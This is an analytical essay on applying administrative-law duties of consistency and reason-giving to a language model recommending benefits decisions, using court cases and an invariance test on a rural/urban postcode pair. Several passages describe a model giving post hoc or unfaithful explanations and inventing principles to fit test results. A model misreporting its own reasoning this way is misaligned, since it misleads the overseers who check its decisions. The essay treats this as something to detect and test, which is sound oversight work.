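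Roberts (2003), in *Ramaprakash v. Federal Aviation Administration*, shows why an agency's reasons have to reach beyond the case at hand. Tilak Ramaprakash, a pilot, had failed to report a drink-driving conviction to the aviation authority, which took almost a year to begin proceedings against him. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, had a rule for dismissing complaints more than six months old unless the authority had good cause for the delay. The Board let this complaint proceed, and Roberts found that it had departed from its earlier decisions in three ways without explaining any of them:

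- It treated the seriousness of the offence as a reason to excuse the delay, although it had refused to do so before.
- It relied on the fact that the delay had not harmed the pilot's defence, although for more than twenty years it had presumed such harm.
- It required diligence from the authority only after the authority had discovered the violation, although earlier decisions required it from the first sign of a possible violation.

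The Board cited one of its own recent decisions in support, but that decision had not explained the change either. The Board also said its approach in later cases would depend on their specific facts. Roberts objected that nobody could now tell what the Board would do in the next case. A model's stated distinction has the same problem if it fits the flagged pair but doesn't let the office predict the next recommendation.

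The FCC still faces complaints of this kind. In July 2026 the MAD Project (2026) asked a court to order the Commission to act on a long-delayed application. The petition alleges that FCC staff rejected four similar proceedings over television stations on the same day, and that after the 2025 presidential inauguration the Commission quickly revived those involving ABC, CBS and NBC but not the one involving Fox.

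### An explanation that a court accepted

In 2016 Baltimore Gas and Electric asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission to charge its customers about $38 million for tax-related costs dating back to 2005. FERC's rules require a utility to claim such costs the next time it applies to change its prices, so that customers pay them in the period when they benefit. The company had not done so in 2005, so FERC refused. The company then pointed to four utilities that FERC had treated more generously.

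Williams and Rao (2020), in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, agreed that the refusal should stand but disagreed about whether FERC had to explain the difference. Rao, writing for the majority, held that FERC had to explain it. She rejected FERC's argument that its staff had made three of the earlier decisions, because an agency remains responsible for what it delegates. She also rejected the argument that nobody had contested those decisions.

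FERC had also identified real differences, and these satisfied the court. Baltimore Gas had waited twelve years without a good reason, while two of the other utilities had waited four and seven. The remaining two had asked to collect only future costs, not those that had already built up. A twelve-year delay matters under FERC's rules because many of the customers who pay will not be the ones who benefited. The majority did not ask whether FERC's staff had considered the length of the delay when they approved the earlier requests.

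FERC explained the differences only after Baltimore Gas had cited the four utilities in its request for a rehearing. The court could accept the explanation because FERC gave it in its decision on that request, which was one of the decisions under review, and not in a later brief.

Williams thought the majority's rule would burden agencies too heavily, because a company could search an agency's old files for a loosely similar case and force the agency to explain the difference years later. He would have required an explanation only where somebody had contested the point in the earlier case. *The Limits of Intra-Agency Precedent in Arbitrary-and-Capricious Review* (2021) argues against this limit, agreeing with another dissenting judge that it conflicts with the agency's duty to explain apparent inconsistencies.

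Rao had relied largely on the court's earlier decision in *ANR Storage v. FERC* (2018). There, FERC had refused to let a gas storage company with 16% of the market charge market prices, though it had let a competitor with 18% do so. Williams accepted the result in *ANR Storage* because the two companies were nearly identical.

His worry about the burden would be serious if a model had made a million recommendations and any two of them could be compared. The worry is much weaker for a flagged pair, whose cases are more alike than the gas companies were. His proposed limit would also free the model from explaining most of its work, since hardly anyone contests a decision to excuse a village applicant.

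### Changing course openly

An agency may depart from its earlier decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has developed this standard into rules for agencies that change position.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a road safety agency that had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency dropped the entire requirement after concluding that the automatic seatbelts most manufacturers planned to fit would not protect people well enough. As the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised the case, this reason supported ruling out the seatbelts but cast no doubt on airbags. An agency's choice must be rationally connected to the facts it finds. An office can apply the same check to a model's principle. For example, slow post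 would justify excusing villagers whose notices came late, but it would not explain why the model also favours villages with next-day delivery.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a change in the FCC's policy on swearing on television. The FCC had tolerated a single non-literal swear word, then decided that even one could violate the ban on indecency. A lower court had demanded a more substantial explanation because the FCC had changed its policy. The Supreme Court held that a change calls for no stricter review than a first decision. The agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that these reasons are better than the old ones.

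*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) added that an agency must consider people who have relied on the old policy. The Department of Labor had abandoned a decades-old position on overtime pay at car dealerships with almost no explanation, although the industry had arranged its pay around that position.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) combined these cases into a test that asks whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed awareness of the change and gave good reasons for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let makers of fruit and dessert flavours for e-cigarettes sell their products. The makers complained that the agency had applied stricter standards than its published guidance suggested. The Court found the refusals consistent with the guidance on three of the makers' four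 points, partly because the guidance had never committed the agency to a clear test.

The fourth point concerned the makers' plans for keeping their marketing away from young people. The FDA had called such plans critical but then did not read them, to save time. It no longer defended this, but argued that the error made no difference because it had refused other companies after reading similar plans. The Court sent this question back to the lower court. It noted that returning a case to the agency is pointless when an error clearly did not affect the result, but it doubted that refusing other companies later was enough to show this.

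The FDA's guidance was loose enough to fit the refusals, so the makers could not show a contradiction. The postal regulator, however, had used one loose phrase to reach opposite results in a single order, so the court could see that the phrase did not explain the difference. A vague principle from a model raises the same problem as the FDA's guidance, because no recommendation will ever contradict it. Testing the principle on a pair of cases it ought to distinguish is more informative than looking for a recommendation that contradicts it.

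The rules on changing course are of limited use in explaining a flagged pair. Bazelon observed in a footnote that the FCC could not defend the quiz-show decisions as a change of policy, because it had made them at virtually the same time. An office cannot use that defence either when one version of a model decides both files in the same week. The rules become relevant when the office replaces the model with a newer version and urban applicants who would have succeeded in March fail in April. The office should then know that the standard has changed and be able to justify the new one, particularly if people have planned around the old one.

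### Reasons given after the decision

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency used when it made the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission had defended an order in court on a new ground, which the Supreme Court refused to consider. Congress had given the judgment to the agency, and a court that upheld the order for a different reason would be making that judgment itself. The agency then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

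In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency's second explanation. The case was about DACA, a programme that protected some 700,000 people from deportation and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme on the sole ground that it was unlawful. After a court found this explanation too thin, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum in June 2018 that gave three reasons: Duke's original ground, the claim that the programme's legality was at least doubtful, and policy considerations such as sending a message of firm enforcement.

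The Court explained that an agency in this position has two options. It can explain its original reasoning more fully, but without adding new reasons. Or it can make a new decision, for any good reason, if it follows the procedures for making one. Nielsen had chosen to leave Duke's decision in place and explain it, so the Court ignored her second and third reasons. Even the doubt about legality counted as new, because an agency that thinks a programme may be unlawful could still choose to do nothing.

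Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, not what the agency itself writes. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". It said the rule makes agencies accountable, because people can respond to the real grounds in time. The rule also gives some assurance that the reasons are not simply convenient in litigation, and it spares the people affected and the courts from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. The government called a new decision with the same result a useless formality, which may often be true when an agency has already made up its mind.

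Duke's original reason failed the *State Farm* test. The legal ruling she relied on concerned work permits and other benefits, so it did not explain why she also ended protection from deportation.

### Departures from practice in Canada, England and the European Union

Canada's Supreme Court restated how judges should review officials' decisions in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). It held that a decision that departs from a longstanding practice or an established internal ruling is unreasonable unless the official justifies the departure in the reasons for the decision. The Court also held that judges may not replace a flawed reason with a better one of their own, much as in *Chenery*.

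The leading English authority is a planning case, *North Wiltshire District Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992). Inspectors who decide planning appeals use their own judgment, so two inspectors may reasonably disagree about whether a house would spoil a view. Lord Justice Mann held that an inspector may depart from an earlier decision on a similar case, but must first consider the importance of consistency and then give reasons for the departure.

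He also offered a test for whether the earlier case matters. The inspector should ask whether deciding the new case a certain way would necessarily mean disagreeing with some critical aspect of the earlier decision, such as how to read a policy or the need for housing. The explanation for a disagreement may be only a few words if the matter is one of taste, but may need to be long in other cases.

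European Union institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural fault, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. In a 1975 case about a cartel of Belgian wallpaper makers, the Court said that the European Commission may give brief reasons for a decision that follows a well-established line, but must set out its reasoning when a decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones.

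The Canadian and EU rules start from a settled practice, and a flagged pair does not show which of its two results is the practice. The benefits model excused many applicants of both kinds and refused many others, so neither result is its norm. The English test needs only one earlier decision, so it suits a pair of files. Under that test, the question is whether somebody who excused the village applicant could refuse the town applicant without disagreeing with any critical part of the first decision. They could if late delivery explains the difference. *Melody Music* is still the closest match, because it concerned two results that the same body reached at about the same time.

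### What would play the agency's part for a model

The courts in these cases could rely on a statute, a record and a lasting institution. A model has these only in part, and mostly because the organisation that uses it supplies them.

A court can measure a difference in treatment against the statute. For the benefits model, the equivalent is the law on late applications and the purpose of the 14-day limit, but the model may never have been given either. If its instructions tell it only to recommend whether to excuse a delay, it has to infer the purpose of the deadline as well as the principle. It could then justify almost any difference by inferring a purpose that fits. And if an organisation cannot state the purpose of a rule, nobody can apply the *Melody Music* test to a model's answer. The office should therefore write down what the deadline is for before it asks the model anything.

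The office can keep a fuller record than most agencies by saving the exact file, the instructions, the settings, the model version and every word of the output. This record does not guarantee that the stated reasons are true, since written reasoning can leave out a feature that affected the decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found.

Brandes reaches a similar conclusion about decision records in general. He tested a record format of his own design on invented cases and found that its automatic check accepted a record whose claim, applied rule and scope were all empty. A false record that was properly filled in passed every check he devised. He therefore concludes that software can verify things like whether the required fields exist, but that verifying whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it.

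An institution matters because it can be held to the reasons it gives. After the Baltimore Gas decision, a utility that files a claim four years late can quote FERC's explanation back to the agency. A model does not retain the principle it stated last week, and stating it does not make the model follow it in the next session. The model also has no authority to commit the office.

Courts also presume that officials behave properly. In the e-cigarette case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FDA's statement that it had not relied on an internal memorandum that would have hurt its case. An office has no good reason to give a model's account of itself the same trust, since that account can include choices the model never made.

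The benefits office is the institution, and the model is more like FERC's staff. FERC could not escape the duty to explain by pointing out that its staff had made the earlier decisions, and an office should not escape it by blaming its software. What the office owes the refused applicant is a separate question about that person's rights. The comparison with staff is imperfect, because FERC could ask its staff what they had done, tell them to do it differently, and expect them to remember. If the office adopts the model's principle as its policy, it has to put that policy into the model's instructions or retrain the model, and then check that the recommendations change.

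### Whether an answer given after the flag is too late

When the office asks for an explanation after a flag, the model has already made its decision. Under the *Regents* rule, the explanation could support that decision only by elaborating on a reason the model had already given. If the model wrote at the time that rural post is slow, a later statement that notices arrive too late to act on elaborates on that reason. If the model wrote nothing, or cited only the short delay, slow post is a new reason and could not support the decision, even if the same model supplies it.

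*Melody Music* is consistent with this. The court ordered an explanation that the FCC had not given before, but it also told the FCC to reconsider the application, so the explanation would support a new decision. The office can do the same by reopening both files, finding out when each notice arrived and deciding again under the stated principle. A human official then adopts the reason and takes responsibility for it. For this purpose, the principle only has to be a good one that the office is willing to apply to everybody, whether or not late delivery influenced the model the first time.

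The office also wants to know how the model will decide thousands of other files, which a court reviewing a single order does not need to know. For the office, when a reason was written is weak evidence of whether it is true. Judges cannot see what an official was thinking or rerun a decision from 1964, so they give more weight to what the official wrote before anyone complained. The office can test a stated principle by rerunning the model. If it adds a delivery date showing that the village applicant's notice came the next day, and the model still excuses the delay but refuses the same file with an urban postcode, then the principle is false or incomplete. This holds even if the model wrote the principle before deciding.

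The courts' worry about a moving target applies even more to models than to agencies. An agency needs months to produce a new memorandum, while a model can produce a new principle in seconds and adjust it to fit the last test result. Before testing begins, the office should record one principle from the model, with its date and exact wording. If that principle fails and the model offers another, the office should treat the replacement as a new claim and test it on files that were not used to produce it.

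## What a person affected by an automated decision must be told

The town applicant wants to know why their application failed and whether an appeal is worth the trouble. They do not need to know how the model will handle thousands of other files. European and American law give people in this position some rights to an explanation, but most of these rights concern a single decision. It is therefore unclear how far they help someone who wants to know why two cases were decided differently.

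### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles anyone seriously affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

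The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to provide this information, but the firm said it was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found against the firm. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, which did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the judgment, but it decided the firm had done enough. The firm had told CK nothing more since the ruling, so she went to the Administrative Court in Vienna to have the judgment enforced.

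The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm had to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's answer.

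The information the firm sent to CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the court good reason to want a check, and it asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used and, the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it had used them. The court called this a genuine right to an explanation. Its main purpose is to let people challenge a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons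 for it.

The judges also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse its user from explaining it. An office that sent an applicant a language model's full technical record would therefore fail to meet the duty.

The judges suggested a simpler method, which is to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. The Vienna court could find this clear enough. It amounts to running an invariance test on a person's own file and telling them the result. The town applicant would learn that the model would have recommended excusing the delay if the postcode had been a village's. Anyone with access to the model can check this statement, and it gives the applicant a strong ground for complaint, but it doesn't explain why the postcode matters.

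The model's stated distinction would fill that gap if it were the one the model used. The words "actually applied" rule out a principle that is sensible but played no part in the decision, so the office should test whether the model used the principle before putting it in a letter.

Based on the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority warned in a letter to the trade body for financial firms that a general description of a scoring method will probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The explanation must deal with the person's own case, and a firm that fails to provide one can be fined.

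Under that requirement, the benefits office could not simply write that it excuses lateness when the notice arrived too late to act on. It would have to apply this principle to the town applicant's file, which contains no delivery date. If the model stated its distinction faithfully, the accurate explanation is that it treated a town postcode as a sign that the notice had arrived in time. An applicant who reads this can reply with evidence that the notice came late.

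The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the benefits model only makes recommendations. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the right probably applies where officials nearly always follow the model, but not where they actually decide for themselves.

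### Two results for one person

Dun & Bradstreet had apparently produced two results for CK, a good one that it sent her and a bad one that led to the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, if the Vienna court confirmed this, the information the firm owed her would include an explanation of the difference. The firm would have to set out the principles that produced the bad result. The ruling does not require anyone to compare CK with another customer.

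This is close to a flagged pair, since the same person's data led to opposite results. But both results were about a real person, whereas a tester made up the village version of the town applicant's file. The ruling does not say that an organisation must create such a file or look for differences that nobody has noticed.

The expert's list of scores would have allowed CK to compare herself with other people, but their data are protected too. The judges held that a firm which thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

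An invariance test avoids the privacy problem because the altered file contains nobody else's data. The office could show the town applicant both versions of their own file, with both recommendations, without revealing anything about a real villager.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, whose current text is reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where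 other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give organisations more time. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not one of those exceptions, so it has applied since that date.

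However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. An organisation could therefore argue that its system is not yet high-risk in law and that nobody can use Article 86 against it until then. The counterargument is that lawmakers expressly postponed the classification rules but not Article 86.

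Article 86 does not mention comparing cases. The benefits office might try to satisfy the article by writing that the model recommended refusal because the application was five days late without a good excuse, and that an official agreed. The town applicant would learn about the postcode only if the office accepted that it was one of the main elements of the decision.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a more demanding reading in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also guide Article 86, and that an explanation must let people recognise discrimination and other breaches of their rights. Under this reading, an office that knew about the postcode effect could hardly leave it out. The argument is plausible because both rights exist so that people can act on what they learn. But the wording differs,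 since Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision rather than the principles applied. BEUC itself is asking for official guidelines to settle the matter.

According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have a limited effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. For the benefits office, the article would matter most when an official makes the final decision, because the GDPR right may not apply in those cases.

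### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

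The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender must name a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

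The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. It said that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on a circular because it is in the regulation.

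The commentary to Regulation B lets a lender explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, though the regulation doesn't require a comparison between two individual applicants. The lender works out that group's average score on each factor and reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the average. It may instead use the averages for all applicants, or another method that produces substantially similar results.

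An adverse action notice identifies what counted against somebody without having to justify it. If the benefits office had to send one, it could write only "postcode". That would tell the applicant more than a vague reference to their circumstances, but it would not satisfy the court in the quiz-show case, which wanted to know how a difference related to the purpose of the law.

### How full the reasons must be in Britain and Australia

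Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use a computer. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts have found many situations in which fairness requires them. Lady Simler, a UK Supreme Court judge, explained how full those reasons must be in *Pan v Minister of National Security* (2024). She gave the judgment in the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from several other countries. 11KBW, a London barristers' chambers, summarises the case.

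Lady Simler held in paragraph 40 that no uniform standard applies to every case, and that what the reasons must contain depends on the context and the nature of the decision. She also observed that courts often judge what fairness requires by asking whether a person can effectively use the right to challenge the decision. Reasons that a body gives voluntarily must meet the same standard as reasons it had to give. An office that chooses to send applicants the model's principle therefore can't excuse a poor explanation by saying it didn't have to send one.

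Courts read reasons in context. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision* collects cases on professional tribunals, in which an appeal over inadequate reasons fails if the court can understand the decision with the help of the evidence and arguments. The file usually helps because it shows what the tribunal must have had in mind, but it helps little with a flagged pair, where the two files contain the same evidence apart from the postcode.

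Australia's High Court set a more exact test in *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013). A panel of doctors had given an opinion on a worker's neck injury, and a statute required the panel to state its reasons. The court held that the panel had to explain the actual path of reasoning that led to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made a legal error.

The judges also held that the panel did not have to explain why it had not reached a different opinion, even one that another doctor had formed. The test therefore requires the stated reasoning to be the real reasoning, but does not require a comparison. Under a duty like the panel's, the benefits office would have to explain truthfully why it refused the town applicant, but not why somebody else would have succeeded. The American court in the Baltimore Gas case, by contrast, required a comparison but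 not proof that the stated difference was the original reason.

### Whether text written by a model can count as reasons

An office could produce all these explanations cheaply by having a language model write them. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a similar plan by Nevada's employment department for disputes over unemployment benefits. A Google system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a ruling and give its analysis. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign it or revise it and have the discrepancy investigated. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

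Some scholars of administrative law think automated decisions should be explained to the same standard as human ones. They separate a legal explanation, which justifies a decision under the law, from a causal one, which describes what happened inside the decision-maker. Suppose a Danish council refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for an ill child. The council has to explain why the child's illness does not count as serious under the statute. It is not expected to describe the official's brain activity, so on this view it does not need to describe a model's internal calculations either, as long as the parent can understand the legal grounds and appeal against them. The council remains responsible for the decision whatever tool it used.

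Supporters of this view have proposed a blind test to maintain the standard. A human and a model each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing which one the model wrote. The official then finalises and signs it.

The comparison with brain activity is a good answer to people who demand a model's source code, but a weaker answer to the worry about post hoc reasons, because the human standard also requires the reasons to be true. Danish law requires an explanation to state correctly the grounds that support the decision, and the Australian test requires the actual path of reasoning. If a scoring system refuses an application and a language model then writes the letter, the letter can be well argued without explaining why the system refused. Critics conclude that generated text cannot supply the grounds of a decision reached in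 another way. The blind test would not reveal the problem, since an invented reason can be as convincing as a real one.

This objection depends on the order of events. If the official reads the draft, checks it against the file and is persuaded by it before deciding, the reasons in the draft contributed to the decision and can count as the official's own, even though a model wrote them.

Jennifer Cobbe, a legal scholar, distinguishes between explaining how a system reached a decision and giving reasons for it. Telling the town applicant that a village postcode would have changed the result explains how the system decided. The stated reason is that their notice arrived in time to act on, and they can dispute this under the law on late applications. The applicant needs both, because the explanation of how the model decides lets somebody check whether the stated reason is the real one.

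Pasquale goes further and argues that in most cases a human must do the thinking. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a human. One of his arguments is that a model merely predicts the next word and has no experience of what a refusal would mean for somebody. This is the weaker part of his case, because describing how a model produces text does not show that its legal analysis is poor.

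Pasquale's stronger argument comes from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required a minister to consider people's submissions before deciding whether to protect the land, but the minister relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what the submissions said. A better summary would not have met that requirement, so a more capable model would not remove the objection. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file, but thinks the core arguments deserve personal attention.

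The duty in that case came from a particular statute, and a benefits official may not have an equivalent duty. Pasquale points to a broader rule in Britain and Australia, under which people may be able to challenge a decision if the official relied on technology instead of exercising discretion. American law has no such rule. He also acknowledges that it can be very hard to establish afterwards whether an official considered the arguments or merely signed what the machine produced.

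The benefits office can investigate this by placing both files of each flagged pair in its officials' ordinary work, with the model's recommendations attached, and giving the two files to different people. Other officials should receive the same files without recommendations, in case officials favour villagers even without the model. If the gap between village and town applicants appears only where officials saw the recommendations, they are largely following the model, and a letter that presents the refusal as an official's own judgment would be misleading. If neither group shows the gap, the officials are correcting the model, and the town applicant should receive the officials' reasons instead of the model's.

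## What a usable statement of the distinction contains

The model's candidate principle is that it recommends excusing lateness when the official notice arrived too late to act on. Before testing this, the benefits office needs to know whether the statement contains enough to test. Naming a difference between two files is easy, but most of the differences a model could name don't explain why it treated the files differently.

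### Any set of verdicts fits some rule

The office ran two versions of each of 200 files, so it has 400 verdicts. Some rule would fit all of them even if the model had tossed a coin for each one, because a rule can simply list the files with their verdicts: excuse file 1, refuse file 2, and so on.

It is even easier to find a principle that fits a single flagged pair. The two files differ only in postcode, but postcode correlates with distance from the office, broadband speed, house prices and much else. The principle that people with poor broadband need longer to apply online would fit the pair as well as the one about late notices.

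One way to tell a principle from a list is to measure how much writing it saves, an approach that statisticians call minimum description length. Suppose the office wants to send its 400 verdicts to a colleague who already has the files. Without a rule, it needs one bit (a single 0 or 1) for each verdict, so 400 bits. With a rule, it sends the rule and a list of the verdicts that depart from it. If there are 20 exceptions, the office has to send their number, which could be anything from 0 to 400, and then identify which 20 of the 400 verdicts they are:

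log₂ 401 + log₂ C(400, 20) ≈ 8.6 + 111.1 ≈ 120 bits

Here C(400, 20) is the number of ways to pick 20 verdicts out of 400. The rule therefore saves space only if its text takes less than 400 − 120 = 280 bits. Well-compressed English takes very roughly one bit per letter, or six bits per word, so the rule can be about 45 words long.

Twenty exceptions is a realistic number. When the office reran unchanged files, 6% of the verdicts changed. Even a statement that always predicted the model's more frequent verdict on a file would therefore get 12 to 24 of the 400 wrong.

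The same calculation shows that the postcode explains little by itself. The rule "excuse rural, refuse urban" has 158 exceptions in the office's results, because the model refused 76 rural versions and granted 82 urban ones. Listing those exceptions takes about 391 bits, which saves nine bits, but stating the four-word rule takes more than nine. McNemar's test showed that the postcode effect is almost certainly real, but the decisions depend mostly on other factors. A principle that explains the flagged pairs has to be compatible with those factors too.

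One flagged pair can never justify a principle on this measure, because recording its two verdicts takes only two bits, and any sentence takes more. A principle can save space only if it also gives the correct verdicts on other files.

Vague or invented words don't help a statement stay within the budget. "Exceptional circumstances" is short, but the colleague could not work out a single verdict from it, so the office would still have to send all 400. If the office invented a word that means "the files in which the model excused the delay", it would have to send the definition too.

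But a rule's brevity cannot show whether the model responds to the postcode or to slow post. If remote postcodes and slow post always occur together in the files, both rules give the same verdicts. Only files in which one occurs without the other, such as a file from a remote village with next-day delivery, can show which rule the model follows.

### A bad answer, a middling one and a good one

Suppose the model answers the office's question like this:

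> The two applicants were in different situations. I consider every application on its merits, and people in rural areas can face particular difficulties.

If the verdicts had been reversed, the model could have given the same answer with "towns" in place of "rural areas". The answer restates the feature that the tester changed and adds nothing that an official could apply to another file.

The answer about late notices is better:

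> I recommend excusing lateness when the official notice arrived too late to act on.

This names a factor that could matter to anyone, wherever they live, but an official would still struggle to use it. It doesn't specify how late is too late, or what happens if the applicant had already been warned about lateness. The files contain no delivery dates, so it is also unclear how the model decides that a notice was late. Two officials who applied this sentence to the same files would often disagree.

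A good answer might read:

> The 14 days are meant to give people a fair chance to apply, but they run from the date printed on the notice. I recommend excusing a delay of up to ten days if the notice took five days or more to arrive, even if the applicant had an earlier warning about lateness. Where the file has no delivery date, I assume seven days for a remote postcode and two for a town. I ignore slow post if the applicant also got the notice by email. So I would excuse a town applicant who was five days late after a notice that took nine days to arrive. I would refuse a village applicant who was also five days late if the notice arrived the next day and there was no other excuse.

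This answer has six parts that the office needs:

- **The underlying feature.** The model responds to how long the notice took, and uses the postcode as a proxy when it has nothing better.
- **A general rule.** The rule covers applicants in any town or village, including ones the model has not yet seen.
- **Scope and exceptions.** The rule stops at ten days' delay and does not apply to people who also had an email.
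- **A link to the purpose.** Slow post matters because it uses up time that the deadline is supposed to give people. The *Melody Music* court wanted this kind of connection from the FCC.
- **Weight.** An earlier warning does not cancel the effect of slow post.
- **Cases on each side.** The two examples reverse the usual link between postcode and result, so they show what the model would do if the proxy failed.

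The answer might still be false, but the office can check it, because almost every sentence in it predicts a verdict that the model may or may not give.

The rule is also too long for the office's 400 verdicts to justify. The four sentences that decide cases run to 61 words, or about 370 bits. The purpose and the examples don't count toward this length, because the colleague doesn't need them to work out a verdict. With exceptions at 5%, each further verdict justifies about 0.7 more bits, so the office would need about 530 verdicts in total to justify the rule, and more to cover the model's criteria for illness and other excuses. Length matters less if the office tests the rule on fresh files, because nobody could have fitted the rule to files that didn't exist when it was written.

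### What a reason commits its giver to

The demand for a general rule is based on how people give reasons. In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that someone who gives a reason is committed to it in later cases, as Kochan (2026) recounts in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*. A reason covers more cases than the decision it supports. An official who excuses a villager "because the notice came late" has given every town applicant with a late notice grounds to expect to be excused too. Drawing on other legal scholars, Kochan adds that people can measure the reason-giver's future conduct against the stated reason.

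Kochan finds two kinds of reason in the American Declaration of Independence. The signers first set out the general conditions under which a people may separate from its ruler, then listed the king's acts to show that the conditions were met. Readers needed the conditions to see the list as more than a set of complaints, and they needed the list to judge whether the conditions applied. The benefits model likewise has to supply both the rule about slow post and the assumption about delivery times that brings the village file under that rule.

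A model keeps no memory of the distinction it stated, so the statement is a commitment only in the sense that it predicts the model's later verdicts. The office has to check those verdicts against the statement.

A reason drawn from one case can also cover too much. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, describes how the case before a judge seems more typical than it is of the cases the rule will later govern. Wanting a fair result for the people in court makes this worse. A principle written with only the village applicant in mind, who was five days late, could also excuse somebody who applied three months late after a slow notice. The office can reduce this risk by showing the model several flagged pairs with delays of different lengths when it asks for the principle.

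One standard for how exact the statement has to be comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for the principles behind the moral judgments of sensible, informed and impartial people. Such judgments come without reasons. The judge looks at the facts and the competing interests, and feels that one interest should win. Rawls defined an "explication" of these judgments as a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same judgment in each. The principles must be general and understandable to an ordinary person.

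According to Rawls, the only way to show that an explication fails is to find a judgment in its range that its principles contradict or leave unsettled. The model's bad answer leaves nearly every file unsettled, and the middling one leaves many unsettled. The good answer gives a verdict on every file with a slow notice, so it can fail by contradicting a judgment. Before comparing a statement with the model's verdicts, the office can check whether the statement is complete by asking two officials to apply it separately to the same 30 files. If they disagree often, the statement is not exact enough to test.

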